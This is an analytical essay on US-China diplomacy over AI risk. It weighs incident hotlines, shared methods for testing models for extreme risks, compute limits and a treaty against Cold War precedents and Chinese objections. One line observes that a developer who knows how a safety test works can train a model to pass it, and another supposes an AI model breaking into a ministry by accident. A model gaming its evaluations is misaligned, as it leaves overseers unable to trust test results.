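*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published a few weeks after the Geneva talks, argues for a warning channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, if thieves stole a powerful model and it began to spread, American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understood the problem.

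The channel that Trump and Xi approved in September would meet some of this need. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it doesn't limit either country's AI or involve verification. Leaders who distrust each other can accept it for the same reason.

Leaders who can communicate directly still have to believe each other's messages. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when diplomatic channels were so slow that Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow. By the late 1960s the ordinary channels were at least as fast, but leaders kept using the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, think that using it had become a way for a leader to invite the other to act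 as if they trusted each other until the crisis was over. Simon and Simon expect this to work only when both leaders see the situation as a crisis and keep their messages private. They think it is most useful to leaders who have no personal trust to draw on.

Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had very little trust in each other. They had never met, and American planes had bombed North Vietnam in February 1965 while Kosygin was visiting its capital, Hanoi. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, they exchanged 19 messages over the hotline. When Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that the forces he was sending to the scene would only investigate, and Kosygin passed the assurance on to Egypt.

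Egypt was also claiming that the United States had joined the war. Kosygin told the Egyptian ambassador that Johnson had personally ruled this out and that Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual. Kosygin believed Johnson partly because he could check the denial, and Johnson had even suggested that he look at where the American fleet was. A Chinese leader who received a message that an American AI model had broken into a ministry by accident would have much less to check it against.

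The hotline's effect also wore off quickly. Israel kept fighting, and within five days of the first message Kosygin was using the line to threaten Soviet intervention. Simon and Simon examined only two crises, 1967 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and the superpowers avoided fighting each other in both. They had few Soviet documents and accept that other things, such as nuclear deterrence, helped end both. Their study makes it plausible that a special channel adds credibility, but it can't show how much.

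A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that during the Chinese balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 depended much less on leaders. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks. It needed no inspectors because a captain could see what the other ship was doing. The two navies reported incidents to each other and met every year to review them.

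The navies continued this work under Ford, Carter and Reagan, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, two months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The leaders' good relations had not prevented the collisions, but the navies already had a procedure for dealing with them.

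AI officials could copy the yearly review, in which experts discuss the past year's accidents without time pressure. The rest of the agreement would be harder to copy, because a government under cyberattack often can't tell who is responsible or whether anyone ordered the attack.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in September 1987, are probably a better model for the AI channel than the leaders' hotline. Each government staffs its centre around the clock and sends notices in agreed formats, at first about missile launches and later also about inspections. The officer on duty does not have to decide whether the sender is trustworthy. In 2013, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and all the leaders involved in creating the centres had left office, Obama and Putin agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well.

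### Shared tests and regular meetings

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, May 2026) suggests that the US and Chinese governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, which are groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or any specialist knowledge of biology. Neither side would have to share its test results.

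Singer, who runs unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, is optimistic because Chinese laboratories have begun to take the subject seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the results resemble his company's.

A country cannot easily do much damage by cheating on an exchange of methods. If China learned how to test models and then hid its results, its models might still become safer, which would also benefit Americans. The main danger is that a developer who knows how a test works can train a model to pass it.

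MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, find a precedent in the superpowers' joint work on verification technology. The best example is probably from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating their size. A 1974 treaty limited the size of tests, but the US Senate had not approved it, largely because of doubts about verification. The Senate approved it in 1990, after negotiators had added better verification procedures. But Reagan and Gorbachev had approved the experiment, so it does not show what scientists could have done without that approval.

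Brookings wants specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly. Getting the right people to attend has been difficult. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, says that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new as AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which quotes him, adds that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Americans are unsure whom to negotiate with. American officials also allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks. If China sent spies to the official meetings too, the United States would lose some information and its experts' time.

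Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for a dialogue. The seven former American officials, who had negotiated with Beijing on behalf of their government, thought only two topics had a better than even chance of leading to progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six, who came from unofficial talks or AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people are too few to settle much, and all of them came through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals.

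Kimmel would begin with a working group on AI and weapons of mass destruction, because the two governments' interests mostly align there. Its members would share low-stakes information at first and move on to closer cooperation if that went well.

### Limits on computing and a full treaty

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Good inspection could in theory make such a pact worthwhile without trust, but most of the equipment that could show whether a party is complying, without revealing anything else, is still years away.

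Plan A, another proposal, would have the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed". China may see them as a covert way to hold it back, and it has been building up its nuclear arsenal instead of negotiating while it is behind. If China evaded a pause that the United States observed, the United States could lose its lead before inspectors were sure of the violation.

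A treaty would extend the limits to other kinds of AI work and add rules for settling disputes and for withdrawing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that an agreement between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". A document that short could contain a promise like the one Obama and Xi made in 2015, that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel describes that promise as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A useful treaty would need many pages to define which models and data centres it covered, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. Kimmel thinks this is unlikely in the near term, as do most of the other people quoted here.

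### The American case against an agreement

Some American critics would support talks but not an agreement. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington research institute R Street, welcomes a crisis channel and praises the Cold War hotline, but warns against signing anything that limits American developers. Its argument is based on history rather than experience of these talks.

The main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and then built warships without treaty limits. The other countries had spent years designing their fleets around the rules, so R Street concludes that the treaty favoured the country most willing to abandon it. R Street fears the same outcome with AI, where cheating would be even harder to detect.

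This is a fair warning about relying on a treaty for too long, but the naval treaty did not fail because cheating was hard to detect. Battleships were easy to see, and Japan gave the required two years' notice before withdrawing. Its navy had long resented being allowed only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had just accepted further naval limits, and later governments were less willing to defend them. The United States also had the shipyards to outbuild Japan once it decided to, whereas a country that fell behind in AI might have less time to recover.

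R Street's other example, the Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban, supports its argument better because that treaty had no inspectors and the violation was secret. R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. But governments could count chips instead, although that measure would also be imperfect.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, has more direct experience. He led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In his account of the 2024 talks, American specialists described the greatest shared dangers while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on chips. He concludes that Beijing sees such talks mainly as a way to get technology.

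McGuire connects this with Chinese military writing, in which leading strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. These strategists believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire thinks gave American and Soviet leaders a personal sense of how close they had come to disaster. Within nine months of the crisis, they had signed the hotline agreement and a limited ban on nuclear tests.

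McGuire would therefore keep the talks narrow and tighten export controls first. In May he put China about eight months behind the United States and thought stricter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to fear American models and want limits on them, and better American AI would help catch any cheating. He considers the alternatives worse: helping China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for a catastrophe to change Beijing's mind.

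His account of the 2024 talks is credible because he worked on the policy and other former officials describe the talks similarly. His forecast of how China would respond to pressure is much less certain. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China has long avoided negotiating where it believes it is behind. It also cites an unnamed adviser to the Chinese government, who said that Beijing may no longer insist on linking AI talks to chips because its laboratories have released such good models since April. This is only one adviser's account, but it suggests that catching up has made China more willing to talk. The Soviet Union likewise agreed to SALT I after it had nearly caught up in missiles.

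Pressure could also damage the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that the analyst Paul Triolo questioned whether closer cooperation on safety could survive tighter restrictions. If the United States gained a two-year lead, it might also see little reason to accept limits of its own.

The Cuban example also has a limit. Even after the missile crisis, the two sides could not agree on inspections, which is largely why the 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions. It banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

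### The Chinese case

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that Americans talk about AI safety in order to contain China. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He also wanted tighter controls on chip-making equipment and on China's use of foreign data centres. One estimate already put China's access to computing power at a seventh of America's. Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to delay China's development.

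The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some limits more than others. A freeze on each country's total number of chips would lock in the American advantage, much as the naval ratio locked in the advantage of Britain and the United States. An equal cap on the size of any one training run would let China catch up to the cap, so Americans have more reason to object to it.

Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that American promises will survive an election. In 2016, Obama and Xi jointly announced that their countries were joining the Paris climate agreement. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. The Iran nuclear deal ended in a similar way.

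Chinese specialists are not generally against cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging accident reports and testing methods, according to aisafetychina, but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises simulating an AI accident. Jiang Tianjiao, also at Fudan, expected little more than a statement of principles from the September summit and thought further progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

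Jiang's view is therefore close to McGuire's view that fear has to come before agreement, though Jiang does not recommend pressure. Chinese academics may be cautious about contradicting their government in public, so their views are better evidence of what Beijing would tolerate than of what it intends.

### Whether leaders or officials should move first

An essay in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that Trump and Xi respect each other's power and are the people best placed to make and enforce an AI deal. It bases this largely on their public behaviour in Beijing, including a long handshake. It also describes the Reykjavik summit as an opportunity that Reagan and Gorbachev missed, but does not mention the INF Treaty, which they signed the following year after officials had worked out the details. A deal that only Trump and Xi could enforce would also be difficult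 to sustain after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy propose that the two governments make a habit of talking before they need to. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, also stresses sustained dialogue in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019 helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. They continued after the official dialogue lapsed, but reviving that dialogue took a decision by Trump and Xi.

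A leader's decision therefore probably has to come first, but it can be a small one that needs very little trust. Kennedy approved the hotline less than a year after Khrushchev deceived him about the missiles in Cuba. American and Soviet officials signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships were using. In both cases the leaders only had to let officials set up an arrangement that would do little harm if the other side abused it.

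A leader risks far more by admitting inspectors than by agreeing to earlier routines, but those routines can make admitting inspectors safer. By the time a leader has to decide, officials may have agreed on what counts as an accident or a training run, tested equipment, and learned whether the other side's reports are usually accurate. Most of this work could continue under a new president who had no particular confidence in Xi, unless he or she ordered it to stop.
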